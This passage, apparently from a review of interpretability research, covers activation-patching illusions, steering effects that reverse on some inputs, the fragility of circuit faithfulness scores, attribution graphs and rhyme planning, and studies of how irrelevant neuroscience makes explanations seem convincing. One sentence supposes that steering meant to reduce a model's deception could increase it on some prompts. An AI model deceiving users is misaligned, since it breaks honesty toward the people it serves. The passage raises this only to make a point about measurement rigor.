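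They repeated the experiment on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. For example, they tried to make the model answer a question about one landmark's location with the city of another. Again, patching a direction in a feed-forward layer could change the answer, while patching the whole layer had a negligible effect.

Any patch of this kind has an equivalent rank-one edit. Let W be the matrix that turns the layer's activations into its output, and let c = u·h′ − u·h. After the patch, the layer outputs

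W(h + cu) = Wh + cWu

Permanently changing the weights to W + abᵀ produces the same output on h if a = cWu and b·h = 1. ROME's formula has the same form, with h as the key. A permanent edit also acts on every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions. An edit can therefore change a fact by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer never stored that fact. This would explain what Hase and colleagues found, but it does not prove that every successful ROME edit works this way.

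### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which several of them had developed. Geiger also co-wrote the published version of the Makelov paper.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation. In the tiny network, unit 3 is the right answer, yet part of its direction (0, 0, 1) is disconnected in the technical sense, because the output weights (0, 2, 1) cancel it. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remaining direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 looks like an illusion too.

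The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shorter length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1 to make the failure worse, but the output then returns to 5. The rescaled test does not support Makelov and colleagues either, because the mixture of units 1 and 2 also gives 5, so in this small example the test cannot distinguish the working pathway from the dormant one. To tell which unit the network uses, we have to look at what it computes without any patch.

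Wu and colleagues also question the experiments on real models. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the direction in the residual stream. They regard the 4.2 percent result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of the model share the task, so a single part may have only a modest effect.

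In the experiment on facts, the researchers fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce the answer it was fitted to, and would probably fail on other facts. Testing on the same pair is a version of circular analysis, which is a good reason not to treat the direction as how the model represents cities. But ROME also fits its value v\* to one new fact, by searching for whatever makes the model output "Rome". The experiment is therefore a reasonable imitation of ROME, though a poor way to study how a model represents facts.

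Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the phenomenon. Wu and colleagues consider a dormant pathway a real and interesting fact about a network's structure. The pathway does exist and the patch does use it, but it is misleading to use it to explain how the network reached its answer before anyone intervened. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places such as the residual stream, through which all relevant information has to pass, and checking more than the final output.

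### Steering that works backwards

Steering has a similar problem when researchers report only its average effect. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes an attempt to steer a model's answers to questions about gun rights. On average, the effect increased smoothly, as it should if steering works. But the effect varied greatly between individual questions, and for a significant fraction of them steering moved the answer in the wrong direction.

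A smooth average is quite compatible with this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering changes the log-odds of the desired answer by 1 on average, and that the effects on different inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The share of inputs on which steering works backwards is then

Φ(−1/2) ≈ 31 percent

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If doubling the steering strength doubles every effect, the average rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 4. The chart of averages looks better, but steering still works backwards on 31 percent of inputs, and it now pushes them twice as far.

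The note gives another example from a study of a sparse autoencoder feature in a name-completion task. Tests on the whole dataset suggested that the feature was important, but it was active for only one of the two possible name orders. Averaging over both orders hides this difference. If an intervention has an effect of 2 on half the inputs and no effect on the rest, the average effect is 1, even though the effect is not 1 on any input.

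This matters most when steering is supposed to make a model safer. An intervention that reduces deception on average could increase it on some prompts, and a few successful conversations would not reveal which ones.

The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average. The share of inputs that move the wrong way would be easier for most readers to interpret, and researchers can calculate it from the same data. Explaining the variation is harder. Researchers who keep dividing the inputs into groups until the results look consistent may find a pattern that exists only by chance, so they would need to check any such grouping on new inputs.

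## Circuit diagrams, from name completion to planned rhymes

Makelov and colleagues took the name-completion sentences in their patching experiments from research on the most studied circuit in any language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and drew the result as a diagram of 26 parts in seven groups. The diagram is so familiar that GPT-5 can recite several of the groups, as an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. A circuit diagram is a larger claim than a label on a neuron because it specifies which parts of a model carry out a task and in what order, and implies that the other parts hardly matter.

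### How researchers traced the circuit

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification (IOI), because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". They made test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the gap between two logits determines the odds between the two tokens:

P("Mary") / P("John") = e^(logit of "Mary" − logit of "John")

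The average gap was 3.56 in favor of the right name, or odds of about 35 to 1.

The parts in the diagram are attention heads, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. A head gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. To find the heads that matter, Wang and colleagues used a variant of activation patching called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the routes from that head to a chosen destination. If the logit gap shrank, the head mattered to that destination. They started with the model's output as the destination to find the heads that feed it directly, then looked for the heads that influence those.

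Three groups do most of the work:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on the position of the first occurrence.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to turn the next group's attention away from "John" (the S stands for subject).
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two smaller groups detect the repeated name in another way. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, for reasons that remain unclear. The last group, the backup name movers, came as a surprise. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5 percent because these backup heads took over.

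The group names are based on more than observations of the heads processing IOI sentences. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most favored tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. The result is still good evidence that the model rules out the repeated name, though not for the role of each head.

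### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the diagram as a whole, Wang and colleagues isolated the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names, a procedure called mean ablation. Let F(C) be the average logit gap that a circuit C produces when isolated this way, and F(M) the gap for the full model M.

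**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The difference was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87 percent of the model's 3.56.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads K are missing from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

This test can reveal redundancy. If a model had two separate circuits that could each do a task, one of them alone would be perfectly faithful. But removing its components from both the model and the circuit would leave the model still working and the circuit empty. The IOI circuit did well when the removed set, K, was random or a whole group of heads. When Wang and colleagues searched for the worst K, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap, so the model has ways of doing the task that the diagram leaves out.

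**Minimality** requires every head to make a difference once some suitable set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, although some made a difference of only about 1 percent of the original gap.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they published. Faithfulness therefore gave no reason to prefer the published circuit, and both circuits did about equally badly in the search for the worst K.

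The tests also left the feed-forward layers running as usual. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The diagram does not show what these layers contribute.

### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small, reasonable changes to the procedure. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of with averages. It also fell when they treated all positions in the sentence alike, although the circuit specifies where each head acts. The score was higher on sentences that name John first than on those that name Mary first.

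The most awkward result came from replacing the signals on individual connections between heads instead of the heads' whole outputs. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of connections, so this method best matches their hypothesis. The median score was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit gaps over all sentences and then took the percentage, while one could equally take a percentage for each sentence and average those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 1:

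- percentage of the averages: (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.1) ≈ 98 percent
- average of the percentages: (75 + 1,000) / 2 ≈ 538 percent

Miller and colleagues found the same kind of difference in real data, including sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers are weak evidence about the circuit, because the percentage becomes huge whenever the model's own gap is near zero. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can match the model on average by scoring too high on some sentences and too low on others.

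Some of these choices change the task. Mean ablation preserves whatever all the sentences have in common, including that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting activations to zero destroys that shared information, so the circuit must also include the parts that determine that the next word is a name. Miller and colleagues showed that the ablation method affects which circuit counts as correct even in tiny models compiled from known programs. An earlier study had reported that three circuit-finding algorithms failed to recover the known circuits fully. But the algorithms replaced activations with those from other inputs, while the reference circuits were based on setting activations to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

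A faithfulness score can also favor the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the IOI circuit with altered versions of the same size. On new sentences, the published circuit gave the model's answer 99 percent of the time. Yet in 33.9 percent of these comparisons, the faithfulness score with mean ablation favored the circuit that matched the model's answers less often. The figure was 4.4 percent when activations from other sentences were used instead of means. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found for IOI and three other tasks, the score favored the worse one in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues also had to replace activations outside a circuit to find out what it would answer, so their measure of "worse" is not independent of the problem they describe. Their result is stronger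 evidence that two sensible tests often disagree than it is of which circuit is right.

### Six circuits under formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests. The first is whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input, counting anything from 40 to 60 percent as equal. The second is whether the model's performance with the circuit removed is unrelated to that of the full model. The third checks for unnecessary connections by comparing the effect of removing each one with the effect of removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

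| Circuit | Performs like the model | Nothing relevant left outside | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that researchers had built into a model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

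Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's without making either less faithful. The two circuits that did better come from very small models.

These failures are less serious than they look in the table, because a circuit that falls even slightly short of the model on nearly every input will fail the first test. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model. The heads in the diagram clearly matter to the task, even though the choice of which heads to include is partly arbitrary.

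### Many explanations for one small network

The strongest evidence that a diagram might not be the only valid one comes from networks so small that researchers can check every possibility. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several procedures give this result, such as

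(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Only the first procedure checks whether both inputs are on. An explanation of the network should establish which procedure it follows and where in the network this happens.

Méloux and colleagues first listed every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each procedure's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each procedure.

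The total of 45,543 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit creates another, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only in unimportant ways. The perfect matches for two different procedures are harder to dismiss, because at most one can be the correct account of how this network computes XOR.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, and language models learn many tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large models, but think anyone who expects this should show why.

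They also ask whether it matters which of the competing explanations is true. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, but someone checking whether a model reached a decision for an acceptable reason needs the true one.

A finished diagram shows one circuit as boxes and arrows, but leaves out the other circuits that scored just as well, the kind of ablation used to score it, and the sentences on which it did badly. Connections that researchers could have omitted also look the same as essential ones.

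### Attribution graphs

The IOI circuit took a great deal of work and covers one kind of sentence. Attribution graphs make it possible to draw a diagram for almost any prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic researchers make them:

1. They train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what the layers compute. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
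2. For a single prompt, they add correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The output then matches exactly.
3. They calculate the influence of each active feature s on each later feature t as A = a_s · w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt.
4. They discard the least influential features. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20 percent of the explained behavior.
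5. They read examples of text that activate the remaining features, label them, and combine related ones into named groups called supernodes.

Without the corrections in the second step, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a perfect match after correction does not show that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

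The last step, grouping the features, relies on human judgment. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, far too many for a readable picture. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that produced all the groups they needed. How they group features depends partly on what matters "for the claim we are making about the mechanism". In their diagram of how a model identifies basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, the group for Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Including it is defensible because it does respond to Jordan, but another researcher could reasonably have drawn a different diagram from the same graph.

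Attribution graphs also don't show why heads attend where they do, because the method copies the attention patterns from the model. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads perform the crucial step of turning attention away from "John". An attribution graph of the same sentence would include the resulting attention pattern without showing what produced it.

### From Dallas to Austin

The diagram that runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" is the introductory example in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Besides swapping Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Without the "Dallas" group the model named other state capitals, and without the "say a capital" group it gave answers that were not capitals. These results fit the two-step account well. The researchers add that a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside the two steps,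 but readers can easily forget the shortcut when they look at the diagram's simple chain.

Lindsey and colleagues hold the changes in each intervention fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically and don't test it independently. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

According to Lindsey and colleagues, even the published diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These diagrams come from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight. As "existence proofs", they show that a mechanism occurs somewhere. They are poor evidence of how a model usually works, because the model may handle the prompts that produce clear diagrams in an unusually simple way.

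### The planned rabbit

In the study's best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because the model writes one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

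When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Replacing those features with one for "green" could make the line end in "green". The same change at other positions had no effect. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" in the middle of the line, which suggests that the model was preparing for the ending.

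Lindsey and colleagues then tried two injected words on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. Such features can therefore control a line's ending beyond hand-picked poems, but this result does not measure how often the model plans when no word is injected. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either their dictionary lacked the right features or the model did not always plan.

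### Rhyme planning in open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) say this work inspired theirs, but object that it rests on "a small number of persuasive examples" and one proprietary model. Anthropic (2025) had released software for drawing attribution graphs of open models, but training a new dictionary for even a modest model takes days on an expensive chip. Maar and colleagues used a much simpler method, which let them test 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

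They chose ten families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. From 85 of these they calculated a steering direction between two families:

1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

They added this at only one token, the last word of the first line or the line break, and used the other 20 lines for testing. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The two exceptions were models that already rhymed poorly without steering. Maar and colleagues used the layer and position where steering had the greatest effect for each pair of rhymes, so these are best-case results.

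Changing the final word doesn't prove planning, because the direction might only alter the model's record of how the first line sounded, which the model could use when it reaches the end of the second. Maar and colleagues therefore tested the words in between. They took a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line of the couplet and the word "trick", and had the model fill in the ending. Without the first line, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than chance only if the rest of the second line leads towards one. Every model did better than chance, and steered lines led towards the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines led towards the original one.

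Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they steered a model from "eye" towards "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, before it reached the noun. This happened in all 23 models.

The rhyme claim has held up better than most conclusions drawn from a striking example. Maar and colleagues showed that models other than Claude also choose words mid-line that suit the coming rhyme, using a fixed set of prompts, a chance baseline and a method that others can repeat. The effect was weaker in small models, and they report that concurrent work by Hanna and Ameisen reached the same conclusion.

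The details of the rabbit example have less support. Lindsey and colleagues described a plan, held at the line break, for a particular word. Maar and colleagues mainly tested for a family of rhymes, and a model could lean towards "-abbit" sounds without having settled on "rabbit". Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In the others, it worked mainly at the last word of the first line, where it is harder to tell a plan for the next rhyme from a memory of the previous one.

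In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads. Copying only those heads' activations from a steered run recovered 59 to 93 percent of the effect in the four couplets they analyzed. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. This looks more like choosing the last few words to reach a rhyme than composing the whole line around it. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", which is too strong a claim for a study of 23 models from four families, tested mostly on couplets and short answers.

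## Do brain images and scientific detail make explanations more convincing?

Maar and colleagues complained of "persuasive examples", and Leavitt and Morcos criticized the "seductive allure of visualization". Both groups assumed that some material persuades people more than it should. Psychologists have tested this idea since 2008, mostly with explanations of human behavior and pictures of brains. They found that a brain image adds little or nothing to an article's credibility, but a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience often makes an explanation more satisfying, at least to non-experts.

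### Circular explanations with neuroscience added

The research began with *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, which Weisberg, Keil and colleagues published in 2008. They described 18 psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked people how satisfying the explanation was, from −3 to +3. One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it too. Its explanation came in four versions:

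- A good version, which gave a reason: people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who does not know the fact.
- A circular version, which only restated the finding: people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves.
- Both of these again, with the added information that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

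The added information doesn't help explain the finding. Judging other people's knowledge has to involve some part of the brain, and naming that part doesn't show why the judgments are wrong.

The participants were 81 people without training in neuroscience, 22 students taking a neuroscience course, and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the circular ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations among the untrained people and the students, but not among the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added. The course did not seem to make the students less susceptible. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, point out that the students were more attracted to the neuroscience than the untrained group was, though 22 students are too few to say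 much about courses in general.

The wording of the explanations may have exaggerated the effect of adding neuroscience. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) noticed that the circular explanation without neuroscience said the curse of knowledge happens "because" people make more mistakes about what others know, so readers could easily see that it just restated the finding. In the version with neuroscience, "because" introduced the brain circuits and the restatement came in a separate sentence, which may have made the circularity harder to spot. The versions with neuroscience were also longer.

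### A brain image beside an article

McCabe and Castel (2008) reported in *Seeing is believing* that pictures of brains make articles more credible. They gave 156 students three short invented news articles, each with a reasoning error. One article claimed that watching television improves math skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text only. The students agreed more strongly that the reasoning made sense when the article came with a brain image.

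The difference was small. McCabe and Castel give an effect size of 0.26, which means the average ratings differed by roughly a quarter of the amount that ratings typically vary. The bar graph was also an imperfect comparison, because the brain images gave the article's argument slightly more support. The argument depended on the two activities using the same part of the brain, and the images showed active patches of similar shape in similar places, while the graph showed only the total activation in the temporal lobe.

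In another experiment, 128 students each read two of the articles, one with a brain image and one with a similarly colorful map of brain activity that was harder to recognize as a brain. They again rated the article with the brain image higher, with an effect size of 0.20. McCabe and Castel treat the effect as established, but their test statistic (t = 1.85) gives a p-value of about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

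The largest effect came from a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies. The 108 students rated their agreement with its conclusion on a four-point scale. Those who saw a brain image gave ratings 0.26 points higher on average, an effect size of 0.40. The image did not affect whether they considered the headline a good summary.

### Ten attempts to repeat the result

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on this finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated the BBC experiment ten times, with a total of 1,971 people, including students, online workers and members of the public. The image's effect ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points, and only one of the ten results was statistically significant (p = 0.048). Even if the image had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result in ten experiments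 would be about 40 percent.

Combining all ten experiments with the original data gave an estimated effect of 0.07 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. This is about a quarter of the original estimate. The size of the original experiment helps to explain why its estimate was so high. An effect of 0.26 points and an effect size of 0.40 imply a standard deviation of about 0.65. With roughly 54 people in each group, a difference is significant only if it is at least

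2 × 0.65 × √(2/54) ≈ 0.25 points

If the true effect is 0.07, an experiment of this size can detect it only when chance inflates the estimate to more than three times that value. Selecting brain-scan voxels for their high correlations inflates those correlations in the same way. An experiment would need about 1,350 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.07.

Other studies also found that images had little or no effect. Gruber and Dickerson (2012) ran an experiment much like McCabe and Castel's and found no significant difference. Hook and Farah (2013) paired invented research summaries with brain images or bar charts, and the brain images did little to change how people rated the research. Michael and colleagues also cite studies of mock jurors in which brain images had little or no influence of their own on verdicts.

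These results do not rule out every effect of images. Michael and colleagues repeated only the experiment in which each person saw a single version of the article, while McCabe and Castel's other two experiments let people compare several kinds of picture. The BBC article also discussed brain scans in its text, so even readers who saw no image read some neuroscience. An essay on the website of the radio station KNKX (2013) suggests that images might matter when they are especially noticeable and readers have no better way to judge the research.

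By the time of these replications, many scholars already believed that brain images are persuasive. Other publications were citing McCabe and Castel's paper nearly 40 times a year, although Michael and colleagues could find no published replication. Some exaggerated its findings. An article in an education journal said that brain images make "both educators and scientists" more likely to believe statements, but McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates and had described their effect as "not large". Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers had "wildly overstated" the "amazingly persistent meme of the overly influential image", a phrase they credit to Martha Farah.

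The idea that brain images and neuroscience make explanations more convincing was plausible, and it suited people who already thought that brain imaging received too much attention. *Critiquing a Classic*, a Discover blog post about the 2008 study of neuroscience text, had warned of another seductive allure, that of "that which confirms what we already thought we knew". *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) supports the warning. Participants in its experiment judged a neuroscience study sound when its outcome agreed with their beliefs, but judged the same study harshly when it did not. The experiment had no version without neuroscience, so it cannot show whether people are especially prone to this bias when they judge neuroscience.

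### Irrelevant text has a larger effect

Michael and colleagues considered whether the public had become more skeptical of neuroscience since 2008. If so, irrelevant neuroscience text should have lost its effect as well. They repeated part of the 2008 text study five times and combined the results with the original data. The text raised ratings of circular explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57).

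Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested text and images together. They fixed the problem with the wording by putting the irrelevant information at the end, after the complete explanation. In four experiments, 385 students rated good and circular explanations on a seven-point scale. Some of the explanations ended with irrelevant information from the social sciences or from "hard" sciences such as genetics and physics. The table shows the average differences in rating:

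| Comparison | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation over circular one | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Neuroscience over no added text | 0.88 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Neuroscience with a brain image over neuroscience alone | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| Neuroscience over social science | – | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Neuroscience over hard science | – | – | 0.33 | 0.36 |

In the first experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised an explanation's rating more than replacing a circular explanation with a real one did. Adding a brain image had almost no further effect. Length cannot explain the whole effect of the neuroscience text, because it also raised ratings more than social science text of similar length.

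The students also took tests of analytical thinking, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from two premises. In three of the experiments, students with higher scores on at least some of these tests were better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But they were mostly just as attracted to the neuroscience as students with lower scores. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that the attraction comes from a belief that the brain is the right place to look for explanations of the mind, not from careless reading.

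Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins controlled for length differently, by shortening explanations with neuroscience and lengthening those without it. Longer explanations received higher ratings, but neuroscience raised ratings independently of length, by 0.23 points on average. Replacing technical terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe" with plain ones such as "brain scans" made no difference, so the effect does not depend on jargon.

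They also asked people to choose between a good and a circular explanation of the same finding, or to say that the two were equal. People chose the good one 63.5 percent of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain and 72.0 percent when both did. When only the circular explanation mentioned the brain, they chose the good one 51.7 percent of the time. Some people said they chose an explanation because the brain made it seem "more factual". Others recognized the problem, including an undergraduate who objected that the frontal lobe information "just states where the processing is occurring".

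The effect may extend beyond neuroscience. According to *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), non-experts are also drawn to irrelevant chemistry in explanations of biology. In both cases, the explanation refers to a more basic level of science. However, three preregistered studies in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) did not reproduce this broader effect. The evidence is stronger for neuroscience text than for scientific detail in general.

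### When the effect appears

The most complete summary of this research is *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) of 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants. Overall, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations mildly more convincing. This effect was very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size varied substantially between experiments. It was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience than when separate groups saw each version.

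The neuroscience also had a stronger effect on how satisfied people felt, or how well they thought they understood, than on how convincing they found a claim or what verdict they reached as mock jurors. Bennett and McLaughlin had not planned to look for this difference, so it needs testing on new data. But it suggests that a satisfying explanation does not necessarily change what people conclude. Bennett and McLaughlin also write that the neuroscience does not improve people's actual understanding.

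A later replication looked more closely at expertise. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, began with a demonstration that one of them had been running in a university lecture since 2008. Each of 887 biology and biochemistry students rated one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation from −2 to +2:

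| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and barely affected the circular one. Results varied so much from year to year that no clear pattern emerged until about 400 students had taken part, many more than in the original study. These results also cover only one of the 18 findings.

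They therefore ran an online study with all 18 findings and 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise and lowered them among people with the most. On the log-odds scale of their statistical model, its effect on the chance of a higher rating is

0.326 − 0.446z

where z is a person's expertise in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.73, which is between a degree in the natural sciences and a PhD in neuroscience or a related field. The exact crossing point depends on the model's assumption that the effect changes steadily with expertise, but the overall pattern agrees with the 2008 study.

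Expertise seems to protect people less reliably from circular explanations than from irrelevant neuroscience. Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that experts were better than other people at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some experts rated circular explanations 2 or 3 out of 3. Only 84 participants had a PhD or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so the study could have missed a real advantage. In an earlier study that Väth and colleagues cite, experts gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap than between the 0.89 and 0.20 in the online study.

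### Data scientists and misleading plots

Research on AI explanations has tested people closer to the readers of interpretability papers. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular tools, SHAP and a kind of model called a GAM, which is easy to plot because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using US census data in which they had planted several common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the plots.

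The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company answer questions about the model. The questions were designed to bring out six possible problems. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Ten people doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, but only four questioned the spike at age 38. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available and popular, although they did not fully understand its output.

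Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the tools' real output. The others saw plots with the input names rearranged, so that the inputs with the least influence on the model appeared to have the most. The two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Few people in either group said they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool.

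The one clear effect of the false plots was to lower people's confidence that the underlying model was reasonable. Both conditions used the same models, so these participants doubted a model because of a false explanation of it. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model after seeing the false plots.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists trust these tools too much. The comparison of real and false plots supports this, but the study had no group without plots, so it doesn't show how much trust the plots created. Approving the model could also have been reasonable, since it was right about 90 percent of the time on test data, and some participants cited its performance figures as their reason. With about 100 people seeing each kind of plot, the survey could have been too small to detect a modest difference.

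Other studies found that explanations can make it harder to notice a model's mistakes. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) describes one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at correcting its inaccurate predictions. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to information overload. In the experiments on saliency maps, the maps did little or nothing to help people predict what a network would do.

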